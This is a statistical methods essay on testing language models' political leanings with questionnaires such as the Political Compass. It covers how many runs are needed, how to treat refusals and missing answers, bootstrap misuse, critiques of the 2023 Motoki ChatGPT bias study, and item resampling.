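Studies with the same number of runs can measure different kinds of variation. Rozado added an opening and an ending to every test item, chosen at random from 18 openings and 28 endings, so the spread between runs includes some effect of the wording. Hanna and Hanna used public chat websites, some of which select the model automatically. If a site switched model versions between sessions, the resulting differences in answers would look like random variation.

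The 95% margin of error on a mean score is 1.59 standard deviations with four runs, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with 20. Going from four runs to ten more than halves the margin, partly because the multiple of the standard error falls from 3.18 to 2.26. Over ten runs, Rutinowski and colleagues found an economic mean of −6.48 with a standard deviation of 0.95, and a social mean of −5.99 with a standard deviation of 0.73. The margins are therefore 0.68 and 0.52. All ten runs fell in the libertarian left quadrant, and the means are far enough from the centre that ten runs are ample to place the model there.

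The 26 newer models differ widely in how many runs they need. Their economic variances average about 0.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of error of 0.36 with ten runs. MiniMax-01 was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.894. Estimating its average to within ±0.2 would take 77 runs.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek V3, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B had an economic standard deviation of 0.000. For each model, nine of the ten runs added nothing to the estimate of the economic coordinate, though all four models varied on the social axis. Ten identical scores don't rule out occasional different ones, because a model that gave a different score in 26% of its runs would still produce ten identical scores about 5% of the time.

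Hanna and Hanna chose 20 runs as a compromise between statistical reliability and practical limits such as usage quotas. They plotted each model's average after one run, two runs and so on, and found that most averages settled within 5 to 10 runs, which they take as confirmation that 20 is comfortably enough. The standard error is a better guide than these curves, because a running average always flattens as runs are added. The twentieth run can move the average by only a twentieth of the difference between that run's score and the previous average. For a model with a standard deviation of 0.7, this last step would typically be less than 0.04 points, while the margin of error would still be 0.33.

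The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is a common summary of stability, but it can mislead on political tests. Rozado reports a median of 6.7% for chat models. The ratio works for quantities such as weight, where zero means "none", but zero on a political axis is the midpoint, and the ratio becomes very large for models that score near it. In the data of Sakhawat and colleagues, Grok 4 has an economic mean of −0.444 and a standard deviation of 0.387, so its ratio is 87%. GPT-5 mini varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.566, but its ratio is only 10% because its mean is −5.931.

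Sakhawat and colleagues measure how much of the variance in scores model identity explains. They take all the runs of all 26 models and split the total variation into differences between models and differences between runs of the same model. Differences between models account for 90% of the variation on the economic axis and 96% on the social axis. The models as a group are therefore easy to tell apart, but two models with similar scores may not be. The share also depends on which models are included, because a set of more similar models would have a lower share even if each model's runs varied exactly as before.

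The main figures developers give for their own evaluations are numbers of prompts, from which a reader cannot infer how many times each prompt was sent. Anthropic sends Claude pairs of requests on the same contested topic from opposing political perspectives, and the automated version covers thousands of prompts. OpenAI's method, published as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to the article *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* on the technology news site The Decoder.

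For an overall average, one pass through many prompts can be enough. Suppose a model's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 when a tester repeats a prompt. For an average over 500 prompts, the standard deviation from this noise is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. For a single topic with five prompts it is about 0.09, so a claim that the model is biased on that topic needs repeated runs. Having a second model grade the same answers can't replace those runs, because it shows how graders differ and not how the answers vary. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two grader models and suggests that they weight the criteria differently.

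### One run, an average or every run

One run per model is reasonable when the claim concerns models in general. Rozado found that the 24 chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to −3.00. The sample size for this interval is 24, the number of models, and the number of runs per model hardly affects its width. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.74. If each model's runs have a variance of 0.25, as in the newer data, using one run per model would have raised the standard deviation to 1.80 and the margin of error from 0.70 to 0.72. A researcher with a fixed budget would learn more about models in general by testing more of them than by testing the same ones ten times.

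Cost matters for single models too. When each item needs its own request, 47 runs of the Political Compass take 2,914 requests. Many of these are wasted on items whose answers almost never change. In the French study, 219 of the 220 answers to the item on whether disabled people should be allowed to reproduce were "strongly disagree". (This count follows from the published mean of 1.005 on a scale from 1 to 4.) A tester who sends items separately can save money by repeating items more often when their answers vary more, as long as the tester averages each item's answers before summing across items.

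A single run can't show how a model's answers differ between users. If a model agrees with a statement in 60% of chats, some users will see agreement and others disagreement, but one run records only one of these answers. Some people defend the single run because users see one answer and never an average. That is true of each user, but it is a reason to make repeated runs, which can show the different answers users get. A single run also can't show how reliable its score is, because a standard deviation needs at least two scores.

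For a claim about one model, the average over several runs is the natural main figure to report, but it doesn't show whether the runs fall on both sides of the midpoint. In the data of Sakhawat and colleagues, Cohere's Command R has a mean social score of +0.584 and a standard deviation of 0.781. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.03 to 1.14, which is only just on the authoritarian side. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of single runs would be libertarian. Grok 4's average is on the economic left, at −0.444, but by the same assumption about one run in eight would be on the right.

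The number of runs also affects Sakhawat and colleagues' main finding, that 25 of the 26 models fall in the libertarian left quadrant and only Command R falls outside it. If they had run each test once, they would have had roughly a one in five chance of finding all 26 in that quadrant.

An average can also conceal two opposite answers. Suppose an item adds −1 to the economic coordinate for "strongly disagree", −0.5 for "disagree", +0.5 for "agree" and +1 for "strongly agree". Two invented models answer it 20 times:

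| Answer | Effect on the coordinate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −1.0 | 0 | 15 |
| Disagree | −0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Agree | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly agree | +1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average effect** | | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

Model A mildly disagrees with the statement in every run, while Model B never gives that answer and strongly agrees in a quarter of its runs. On average, the item contributes the same amount to both models' coordinates.

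In the French study, Llama 3.1 came close to model B's pattern. On the item "my country, right or wrong", Hanna and Hanna report a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 1.317 over 20 runs, with answers coded from 1 to 4. Only one set of 20 answers fits both numbers: 12 times "strongly disagree", twice "disagree", once "agree" and five times "strongly agree". The mean is therefore closest to "disagree", an answer the model gave only twice. Hanna and Hanna used the model through a third-party website, so some of the variation may come from that site's settings.

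A pattern like this is easy to miss with only a few runs. If a model gives the minority answer a quarter of the time, the chance that this answer never appears is 32% in four runs, 6% in ten and 0.3% in 20.

Total scores may not reveal two peaks in the answers to an item either. If each item goes out in a separate request, opposite swings on different items partly cancel, and the totals tend towards a bell curve even when several items have two peaks. Only counting the answers to each item shows those peaks. If the model answers all 62 items in one response, as in the French study, it may keep to the political position it took at the start. The totals can then form two clusters, and the mean may fall between them, where no run scored.

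Estimating a whole distribution takes far more data than estimating an average. Estimating a share of 25% to within ten percentage points takes about 72 runs, and ten runs are too few to establish the distribution's shape. A distribution should therefore be interpreted cautiously, but it is still worth reporting. Publishing every answer from every run takes almost no extra work once the runs exist, and it allows others to count crossings of the midpoint or look for double peaks. The text of a study can then stay short, giving the mean with its interval, the standard deviation on each axis, the number of runs on each side of the midpoint, and any items on which the model took both sides.

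Separate figures for the two axes are more useful than a combined one. Sakhawat and colleagues also report a "volatility" that combines both standard deviations. DeepSeek V3's volatility is 0.331, all of which comes from the social axis.

### Refusals and other missing answers

Some requests produce no usable answer because the connection fails, the model refuses, or the reply doesn't match any option. These cases need different treatment, because refusals often depend on the test statement, while technical failures usually don't.

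Levy Yeyati and colleagues planned 3,720 requests and got no usable answer to nine of them. Eight requests to Mistral Large failed because of the provider's rate limits, and one reply to a French item was not a number. The researchers left out all nine rather than filling in values. When a tester averages each item over its runs, leaving out one answer of four has the same effect as replacing it with the mean of the other three. That is harmless here because only nine answers were missing, most of them for technical reasons.

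Refusals can be far more common. Rozado found that an average of 11% of chat models' responses were invalid. Rates ranged from below 1% to 33%, the highest being for GPT-4, which often replied that it had no political preferences. The rate also depends on how strongly the prompt is worded to get an answer. The average rose to 20% in a second round that left out the closing instruction to choose an option and used a lower temperature and longer replies.

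Rozado retried an item up to ten times if the model gave no valid answer. If none came, the item stayed blank, except in three tests that do not accept blanks, where the program picked an option at random. Only 105 of 96,240 items were filled in this way. Retrying can hide refusals from the score, so this low number does not show that refusals hardly mattered. If a model refuses an item 90% of the time, ten tries will still produce an answer in 65% of runs, and the score will reflect only the few attempts in which the model answered.

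Leaving an item blank also affects the score. "Agree" on the free-market item has a weight of 0, so a program that gives blanks a weight of 0 scores a refusal on that item as agreement. Because of the constants in the conversion formula, a model that refused all 62 items would score +0.38 on the economic axis and +2.41 on the social axis, and would appear authoritarian.

In an invented example of how much the rule can matter, a tester sends the free-market item 20 times and gets eight "disagree" answers, two "agree" answers and ten refusals. As before, "disagree" shifts the coordinate by −0.75 and "agree" by 0.

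| Treatment of the ten refusals | Average effect on the economic coordinate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.60 |
| Give them a weight of zero | −0.30 |
| Replace them with random options | −0.49 on average |
| Assume "strongly disagree" every time | −0.80 |
| Assume "strongly agree" every time | −0.18 |

If six items behaved like this one, the choice between the first two rules would move the coordinate by 1.8 points. More runs would make the estimate of each of these figures more precise but would not remove this difference.

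The most transparent solution is to count "no answer" as a fifth outcome and report its share for every item. The tester can then calculate the score from the valid answers and describe it as the score when the model answers. The last two rows of the table give limits that hold whatever the model would have chosen. If the limits for the whole coordinate lie on both sides of the midpoint, the data do not support a claim about which side the model is on. The tester can resend requests that failed for technical reasons. The tester should set these rules before seeing any scores, because each rule tends to produce a different result.

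Sometimes a model refuses the whole test. Hanna and Hanna planned to include Claude, but it would not give the required numbers despite several attempts. Their prompt contained all 62 statements and told the model not to answer as a neutral observer. Sakhawat and colleagues sent Claude 4 Sonnet one statement at a time, as part of a "standardized political attitude survey", and got an economic score of −4.620 in all ten runs. The different prompts may explain the different results, but the two studies may also have used different versions of Claude. A results table would mislead readers if it left out a model that refused, or if it reported −4.620 ± 0.00 without the prompt.

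## Bootstrapping the runs: the 100-round ChatGPT study and its critics

A tester who has collected a set of runs still needs an interval around the result. For an average, the tester can calculate it from the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Other results, such as a median or the correlation between two sets of answers, have no such simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data they already have. The 2023 ChatGPT study by Motoki and colleagues made the method familiar in political testing, and the dispute over that study shows which problems the bootstrap can and cannot fix.

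### The bootstrap as an algorithm

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the method as a short recipe. For test runs it goes as follows:

1. Make n runs and compute the figure of interest, such as the mean score.
2. Draw n runs at random from these n, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will come up more than once and others not at all. The result is a resample.
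3. Compute the same figure for the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 10,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 figures as the standard error, and the range of their middle 95% as a confidence interval (the percentile interval).

Bootstrapping uses the collected runs to represent all the runs the model could produce. Resampling them simulates collecting a new set, so the variation among resamples approximates the variation among new sets.

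The five invented runs from the first section had economic scores of −5.2, −4.6, −5.0, −5.6 and −4.6, with a mean of −5.0. Three resamples might look like this:

| Resample | Runs drawn | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.2, −5.2, −4.6, −5.6, −5.0 | −5.12 |
| 2 | −4.6, −4.6, −5.0, −4.6, −5.2 | −4.80 |
| 3 | −5.6, −5.0, −5.6, −5.2, −4.6 | −5.20 |

Five runs can be resampled in only 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered ways, so a computer can list them all. The means of these resamples average exactly −5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and the middle 95% lie between −5.32 and −4.68. Drawing a million more resamples would only repeat these means. The bootstrap is useful for estimating the spread, but the average of the resamples is no better an estimate than the original mean, because the resamples scatter around that mean.

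With so few runs, the bootstrap also understates the spread. The usual formula for an average gave a standard error of 0.19 and an interval from −5.5 to −4.5. The percentile interval is about 40% narrower, and it makes no allowance for how poorly five scores determine a standard deviation. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples. The shortfall is about 18% for the mean of ten scores from a bell-shaped distribution and about 2% for the mean of 100. The usual formula, which uses a larger multiple of the standard error, is therefore better for a tester with four or ten runs.

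### The 100 rounds

Motoki and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers resemble those of one US party's supporters. Their prompt contained all the Political Compass statements and asked how the model, an average Democrat and an average Republican would each answer them. They sent the prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7 and shuffled the statements each time.

The model's own answers varied most on the first item, on globalisation, with a standard deviation of 0.905 around a mean of 1.78 on a 0-to-3 scale. When Motoki and colleagues converted each round into coordinates, some rounds fell on the opposite side of an axis from the rest. Victor Rodrigues, one of the three researchers, said in a University of East Anglia statement that a single round is not enough, because even in the role of a Democrat the model sometimes leaned right.

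For each item and each role, the researchers drew 1,000 resamples from the 100 answers, computed the mean of each resample and averaged the 1,000 means. They call the result the bootstrapped mean. They then fitted a straight line across the 62 items:

default answer to item i = constant + slope × persona's answer to item i + error

The slope is positive if the default answers rise and fall with the Democrat's from item to item. The standardised coefficient is the slope rescaled to equal the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The t statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and a slope is conventionally considered distinguishable from zero if its t statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. Motoki and colleagues also ran the comparison with "radical" versions of both personas.

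| Persona | Slope | Standardised coefficient | t statistic | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.957 | 35.1 | 92% |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.935 | 25.9 | 87% |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | −0.118 | −0.8 | 1% |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | −0.859 | −17.0 | 74% |

ChatGPT's default answers closely followed those it gave as an average Democrat and had no detectable linear relation to those it gave as an average Republican. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a "significant and systematic political bias" towards the Democrats. The default answers also had correlations of 0.97 with those it gave as a supporter of President Lula in Brazil and 0.98 with those it gave as a Labour supporter in the UK. As a placebo test, the researchers asked the model to write politically neutral questions and then answer them in the same three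 roles. The default answers matched both parties' about equally, as would be expected if the first result reflected politics.

### What 1,000 resamples added

According to the university's statement, the bootstrap served to "further increase the reliability" of the inferences. The study's published item means and standard deviations are detailed enough to check this claim. The calculations below are derived from those figures and do not appear in the study.

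With 100 answers and a standard deviation of 0.905, the mean of the first item has a standard error of 0.905/√100, or about 0.09. Its 95% interval runs from 1.60 to 1.96. Averaging the means of 1,000 resamples gives the plain mean of 1.78 again, plus a small random error from the resampling. That error is typically 0.09/√1,000, or about 0.003. Drawing more resamples reduces only this error:

| Resamples | Typical gap between bootstrapped mean and plain mean | Standard error of the item's mean |
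|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |

Only more rounds would reduce the figure in the last column, because each round adds a new response from the model, while resampling only reuses answers already in the file. With 10,000 rounds, the figure would fall to 0.009.

The resampling had no visible effect on the main result either. A regression on the plain means gives a slope of 0.838, a constant of 0.123 and a standardised coefficient of 0.957 for the average Democrat, all matching the published values to the last decimal place. Motoki and colleagues used the centre of each bootstrap distribution, which they already had from the plain means, and did not carry its spread into the regression.

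It is easy to mistake "1,000 repetitions" for a sample size. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), a paper on adjusting models without access to their internals, uses 10,000 resamples and explains that this number affects only the numerical precision of the interval. The sample size is still the number of test examples, so one benchmark with 45 questions has a wide interval.

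### What the t statistic of 35 measures

The regression has 62 observations, one per item, each a pair of means. The standard error of the slope, 0.838/35.1 or about 0.024, reflects how far these 62 points lie from the fitted line. The large t statistic, about 35, therefore does not by itself show that the result would hold up in new rounds.

Most of that distance comes from lasting differences between the items, not from random draws. The points have a variance of about 0.026 around the line. If the default's and the Democrat's answers vary independently between rounds, noise in the two means accounts for about 0.006 of this, or a quarter, and the lasting differences account for the rest. For instance, on whether the rehabilitation of some criminals is a waste of time, the default averaged 1.67 and the Democrat 1.29. An unlimited number of rounds would remove only the noise and raise the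 t statistic from 35 to roughly 40.

The statistic therefore concerns whether the default answers and the Democrat's answers would also be correlated on other items like these 62, which is closer to what item resampling tests. It does not show how much the slope would change if someone ran the 100 rounds again.

A tester can use the bootstrap properly by redrawing whole rounds. Each resample consists of 100 complete rounds, each with all its items and all three roles. The tester recomputes the item means and the correlation for every resample, and the spread of the correlations gives the confidence interval. Such a reanalysis is possible because Motoki and colleagues put their data in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse.

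Resampling each item separately, as the study did, is adequate for the mean of one item but not for a figure that combines items. Suppose two items each add +0.5 or −0.5 to a coordinate, with equal probability, and always have the same sign within a response. Their sum is then +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1 and a standard error of 0.10 over 100 rounds. Separate resampling treats the two items as independent, so they sometimes cancel, and the estimated standard error falls to 0.07. With 62 items in one response, the standard error could be underestimated by much more.

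*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follows the better practice of resampling entire simulated participants in its bootstrap. Each participant is one seeded run of the model, so all the answers from a run stay together. The paper limits the conclusions it draws from the intervals to that configuration under those prompts. Broader conclusions require repeating the experiment with other models and wordings.

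*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) uses language models as participants in economic experiments and corrects their answers with human data. Because a researcher can easily collect enough model answers to shrink an ordinary interval to almost nothing, the study repeats the entire analysis 20 times, each time redrawing the simulated persons and refitting the correction, so that the interval includes uncertainty from every stage. For a political test, the equivalent is to redraw whatever the claim is supposed to generalise over, since redrawing rounds supports a claim about only one prompt.

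These statistical objections don't overturn the correlation of 0.957. The bootstrapped means were redundant, and the t statistic tests a narrower claim than it seems to, but the default and Democrat columns do resemble each other. The more damaging criticisms concern how the prompt produced that resemblance.

### Which model answered

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published most of these criticisms in 2023 in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that developers could reach through a programming interface, rather than ChatGPT. The researchers had justified the choice by saying that ChatGPT was based on the GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003.

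The critics are right that the published coefficients describe text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT, but this does not explain the result. Colin Fraser, who posted a series of tests on Twitter, gave the prompt to ChatGPT itself and also found more agreement with the Democrat than with the Republican, at least with the parties in their original order. The Birchtree blog article *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his posts.

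### A prompt that rules out refusing

When Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT directly for its opinion on the 62 statements, it often declined. The GPT-4 version refused on 52 statements and answered only 5 directly, while the GPT-3.5 version refused on 33 and answered 24. In the remaining cases, the model said that it had no personal opinions but offered a view anyway. With a multiple-choice format, both versions answered about 80% of the time. In the 2023 study the model never refused. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the study's even more restrictive prompt, which demanded a machine-readable list with four fields separated by vertical bars. They guess that OpenAI had trained its models to follow such format instructions closely.

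The results therefore show which option the model picks when it has to pick one. This is a legitimate thing to measure, and most Political Compass studies do so, but it is poor evidence of what users encounter if they ask open questions and often get a refusal. OpenAI similarly says that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use.

### All the statements in one request

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model might have answered differently if it had received each statement in a separate session, because earlier answers in a response can influence later ones. They also cite evidence from Fraser, which they consider strong, that the model loses track of the task partway through the long prompt and then answers every question the same way.

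Shuffling the statements helps only in part. It keeps an effect of position from always falling on the same few items, but spreads it over all of them. If the model gives careless answers in the last third of every response, about a third of the answers to each item will be careless, and they will still affect the mean after any number of rounds.

The model cannot have answered every statement alike in the 2023 data, because the default means range from 0.31, for the statement that "our race" has many superior qualities, to 2.14, for the statement that corporations require environmental regulation. Smaller lapses into uniform answers are still possible, but the means alone cannot show how common they were.

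### The default answer alongside the party answers

The request that produced the study's "default" answer to a statement also named the two parties and asked for their views, which could have turned a general question into a partisan one.

The supplementary tables contain a sign of this, though Motoki and colleagues interpret it differently. They collected the default answers three times, once each alongside US, Brazilian and British personas. If the personas had no influence, the three sets of default means should differ only by chance. The table shows four items with large differences. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the published standard deviations.

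| Item | With US personas | With Brazilian personas | With British personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalisation should serve humanity | 1.78 (0.09) | 2.13 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.02) |
| I'd always support my country | 1.42 (0.08) | 1.07 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.04) |
| Inflation matters more than unemployment | 1.36 (0.07) | 1.72 (0.06) | 1.09 (0.05) |
| The freer the market, the freer the people | 1.62 (0.05) | 1.58 (0.05) | 1.10 (0.04) |

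On the free-market item, the mean lies closer to "agree" in the US set and closer to "disagree" in the British set. The gap of 0.52 is about eight times its standard error. If only chance were at work, even the largest of 62 differences would rarely exceed three or four standard errors. Motoki and colleagues call the means slightly different and treat this as support for bootstrapping. But each bootstrap draws from only one set, so its spread cannot reflect differences between sets. The most likely cause is the change of personas in the prompt, although other conditions, such as the date, may have changed too.

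### Reversing the order of the parties

Fraser's most important test changed only the order of the parties in the prompt. The original prompt always asked for the Democrat's choice before the Republican's. When Fraser put the Republican first, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican more often. Across all the tests, it agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time.

A plausible explanation is that the model writes its own choice and then, in the next field, the choice of the first-named party. If it tends to repeat what it has just written, that party will seem to share its views. The layout of the answer would then cause the resemblance, by leading the model to repeat its default answer for the persona.

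Position cannot fully explain the results. In the original data, the radical Republican's answers had a correlation of −0.859 with the default, so the model did more than fill in columns mechanically. Fraser also tested ChatGPT rather than text-davinci-003, and the size of the effect may differ between the two. Even so, the study's main claim depends on the contrast between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and that contrast reversed when their order was swapped. The placebo test cannot rule out this order effect, because on neutral questions both parties are supposed to agree with the default, whichever comes first.

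Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements in every round but kept the parties in the same order. More rounds would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on one item a model sides with the first-named party in 81% of rounds and with the other party in the rest.

| Order in the prompt | Rounds | Sides with the Democrat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat first | 100 | 81% | 73% to 89% |
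| Democrat first | 10,000 | 81% | 80% to 82% |
| Republican first | 100 | 19% | 11% to 27% |
| Half the rounds in each order | 100 | 50% | about 42% to 58% |

With the Democrat first, the interval closes in on 81% as the number of rounds grows, although the model in this example has no preference for either party. Resampling the first 100 rounds would give much the same interval as the first row. Only the last design reveals that the apparent preference comes from the order, and it needs no more rounds than the first. (Its interval is slightly narrower than that of a simple sample because exactly half the rounds use each order.)

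Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the researchers expected repeated sampling to correct a model's errors. Sampling averages out whatever changes from round to round, but a fixed feature of the prompt pushes every round in the same direction, so its full effect remains in the average.

Narayanan said the study had at least four flaws, each fatal on its own, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*. That judgment is too harsh on the choice of model, since Fraser reproduced the original result in ChatGPT. It seems fair for the reversal, at least for the comparison between the two parties.

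### Personas instead of people

Even with a well-designed prompt, ChatGPT would have to invent the Democrat and the Republican itself. If it plays these personas badly, its ordinary answers can appear biased when they are not. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*.

On the statement that the rich are too highly taxed, the simulated average Democrat's answers had a mean of 1.50 and the simulated average Republican's a mean of 1.06. The Democrat thus agreed more than the Republican, the opposite of what one would expect from US politics. The simulated supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro in Brazil showed the same pattern, with means of 1.27 and 0.55. The standard errors were about 0.1 or less, so more rounds would hardly change either pair of means. The radical US personas differed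 in the expected direction, with means of 0.90 for the Democrat and 1.76 for the Republican.

In the same expert reaction, Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected that the Political Compass is a popular online questionnaire and not a validated research tool. Motoki and colleagues had anticipated this objection in the study. They compare answers item by item and do not use the coordinates, so they only need the answers to depend on political beliefs. This is a good defence of the questionnaire, but it makes the quality of the personas more important, because they are then the only standard of comparison.

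Later researchers have replaced the 2023 study's benchmark. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) calls the earlier design innovative but compares ChatGPT's positions with real-world data on people who hold similar views.

In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) proposed a more radical hypothesis, that a chatbot's political bias may not exist independently of its users and their questions. If so, no questionnaire could measure it, however many rounds a tester ran, and researchers would need records of real conversations. In their newsletter article, they are more moderate, accepting that ChatGPT may express liberal views to users but concluding that the study provides little evidence of it.

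### What the 2025 follow-up changed

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) changed several features of their earlier study that critics had objected to. Victor Rangel had published the earlier study as Victor Rodrigues.

| | 2023 study | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4-0314, a fixed snapshot |
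| Temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
| Rounds | 100 | 200 per persona |
| Roles in one request | Default, Democrat and Republican | One |
| Comparison | The model's own personas | Survey answers from Americans |
| Items in the regression | 62 | 19 |
| Statements in one request | All, shuffled | All, shuffled |
| Averages | 1,000-fold bootstrapped means | 1,000-fold bootstrapped means |

Because each request assigns only one role, the model cannot copy the answer of a first-named party. The human benchmark, taken from a 2021 survey by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, meets Armstrong's objection at least for the left-wing and right-wing positions. But the follow-up no longer measures the model's default. GPT-4 answered as an "average American", so the result shows how accurately it portrays the public. A model could do that badly without leaning the same way in its own answers.

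The authors name one shortcoming of the 2023 study, that it did not show whether the averages stabilise as the rounds accumulate. They now plot the running average for each question, report that it starts to stabilise at about 100 rounds, and continue to 200 to be sure. As in the French study, the flattening is weak evidence, and it would also have occurred with the Democrat and Republican in a fixed order. The average approaches the mean of all the answers, weighted by their probabilities, whereas the authors suggest that the most probable answer comes to dominate the sample.

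In the regressions, the simulated American's answers had a slope of 0.752 (standard error 0.164) on those of left-wing Americans and 0.447 (standard error 0.070) on those of real average Americans. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 portrays the average American as more left-leaning than the public is.

The standard error for the simulated American is about seven times that of the Democrat regression in 2023, even though the number of rounds doubled. Only part of the increase comes from having 19 items instead of 62, because the two regressions also use different scales and benchmarks. Still, the comparison confirms that the number of rounds does not determine the standard error. The difference between the two slopes is 0.305. If their errors were independent, this difference would have a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.65, which includes zero. The errors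 are probably not independent, since both slopes use the same items and the same left-wing answers, so the two coefficients alone do not show whether the difference is real. A direct test could give stronger or weaker evidence of a difference than this calculation does.

In part of the follow-up, GPT-4 wrote short opinion essays instead of answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 19 themes, the researchers collected 20 essays each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. Another model scored how similar the general essays were to the left-wing and right-wing ones. They were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing essays on four, with two ties.

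Comparing each of the 20 general essays with each of the 20 left-wing essays gives 400 scores per theme, but these come from only 40 texts, and one unusual essay affects 20 scores. A significance test that treated the 400 scores as independent would overstate the evidence, as would one that counted bootstrap resamples as data. A bootstrap for this design should resample the essays and recompute the scores from them.

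### What survives

The case for repeated runs still holds, because the 100 rounds showed that a single pass through the questionnaire could give an unrepresentative answer on many items and occasionally put the model on the other side of an axis. The detailed item tables also remain useful, since they let others check the regression and find the differences between the three default sets.

The match between the model's default answers and those of a Democrat is not a valid measure of bias, because it depends on personas that the model invented and on a party order that nobody varied. The 2025 results do not change this, since they concern a different model in a different role.

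Studies that did not ask for party answers in the same prompt provide better support for a leftward default in forced-choice tests. Weber and colleagues also ran the test 100 times on GPT-4. Without an assigned role, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored in the libertarian left quadrant on average. When GPT-4 was assigned roles from each of the four quadrants, its scores moved towards the matching position in all four cases. The party-order problem does not affect these results, but they still depend on the multiple-choice format and the wording of the prompt.

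A tester repeating the 2023 comparison today could fix most of its problems at little cost. Each request would contain one statement and one role (default, Democrat or Republican), with no mention of the other roles. With 62 statements, three roles and 100 repetitions, this would take 18,600 short requests instead of 100 long ones. Because each answer would come from an independent request, the tester could compute a confidence interval by resampling the 100 answers within each combination of role and statement and recalculating the correlation each time. The tester could also compare the personas' answers with survey data to check whether they resemble those of real voters.

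## Resampling the questions instead of the runs

A bootstrap that redraws runs puts the same 62 statements into every resample, so it cannot show whether a result depends on a few of them. That is a risk on the economic axis, where a single item out of 18 can move the coordinate by more than a point. Item resampling redraws the questions instead, using the answers already collected.

### Redrawing the items in pairs

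Levy Yeyati and colleagues used item resampling to compare languages, with four runs per model in each language. For the difference between French and English on the economic axis, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each item and each language, average the item's weight over the four runs.
2. For each item, subtract the English average from the French one. Leave out any item that has no valid answer in one of the languages.
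3. Draw 18 items at random from the 18 economic items, putting each one back before the next draw. Each item brings its French and English averages along as a pair.
4. Add up the 18 differences and divide by 8, which gives the language difference in compass points. (The constant in the conversion formula cancels out.)
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of results.

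An invented questionnaire with four items shows the effect. The figures are already in compass points.

| Item | French | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| B | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| D | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| **Sum** | **−2.50** | **−1.50** | **−1.00** |

Each resample is in effect a slightly different questionnaire. A resample with items D, D, A and B gives a difference of −2.00, while one with A, B, C and C gives 0.00.

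Keeping the pairs together matters because items differ greatly in their weights whatever the language. Item B adds −1.00 in both languages, so it contributes nothing to the difference. If a tester redrew the French and English items separately, B might appear twice in the French set and never in the English set, which would create a two-point gap unrelated to language. In this example, the standard error of the difference is 0.79 with pairing and 1.06 without.

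*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends the same pairing when two models answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is usually positive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the two models' question scores have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 and no random noise, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

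### Mistral Large in French and English

Mistral Large scored −4.870 on the economic axis in English and −6.183 in French. The difference is −1.312, with a standard deviation of 0.315 over the four runs. The usual formula for four runs gives a margin of 0.50, which can be compared with the item interval that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report.

| Redrawn unit | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
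|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.16 | −1.81 to −0.81 |
| Items | about 1.05 | −3.19 to 0.94 |

(The run interval pairs the first French run with the first English run and so on, which is arbitrary because the runs are independent. Treating the two languages as separate samples gives about −1.7 to −0.9.)

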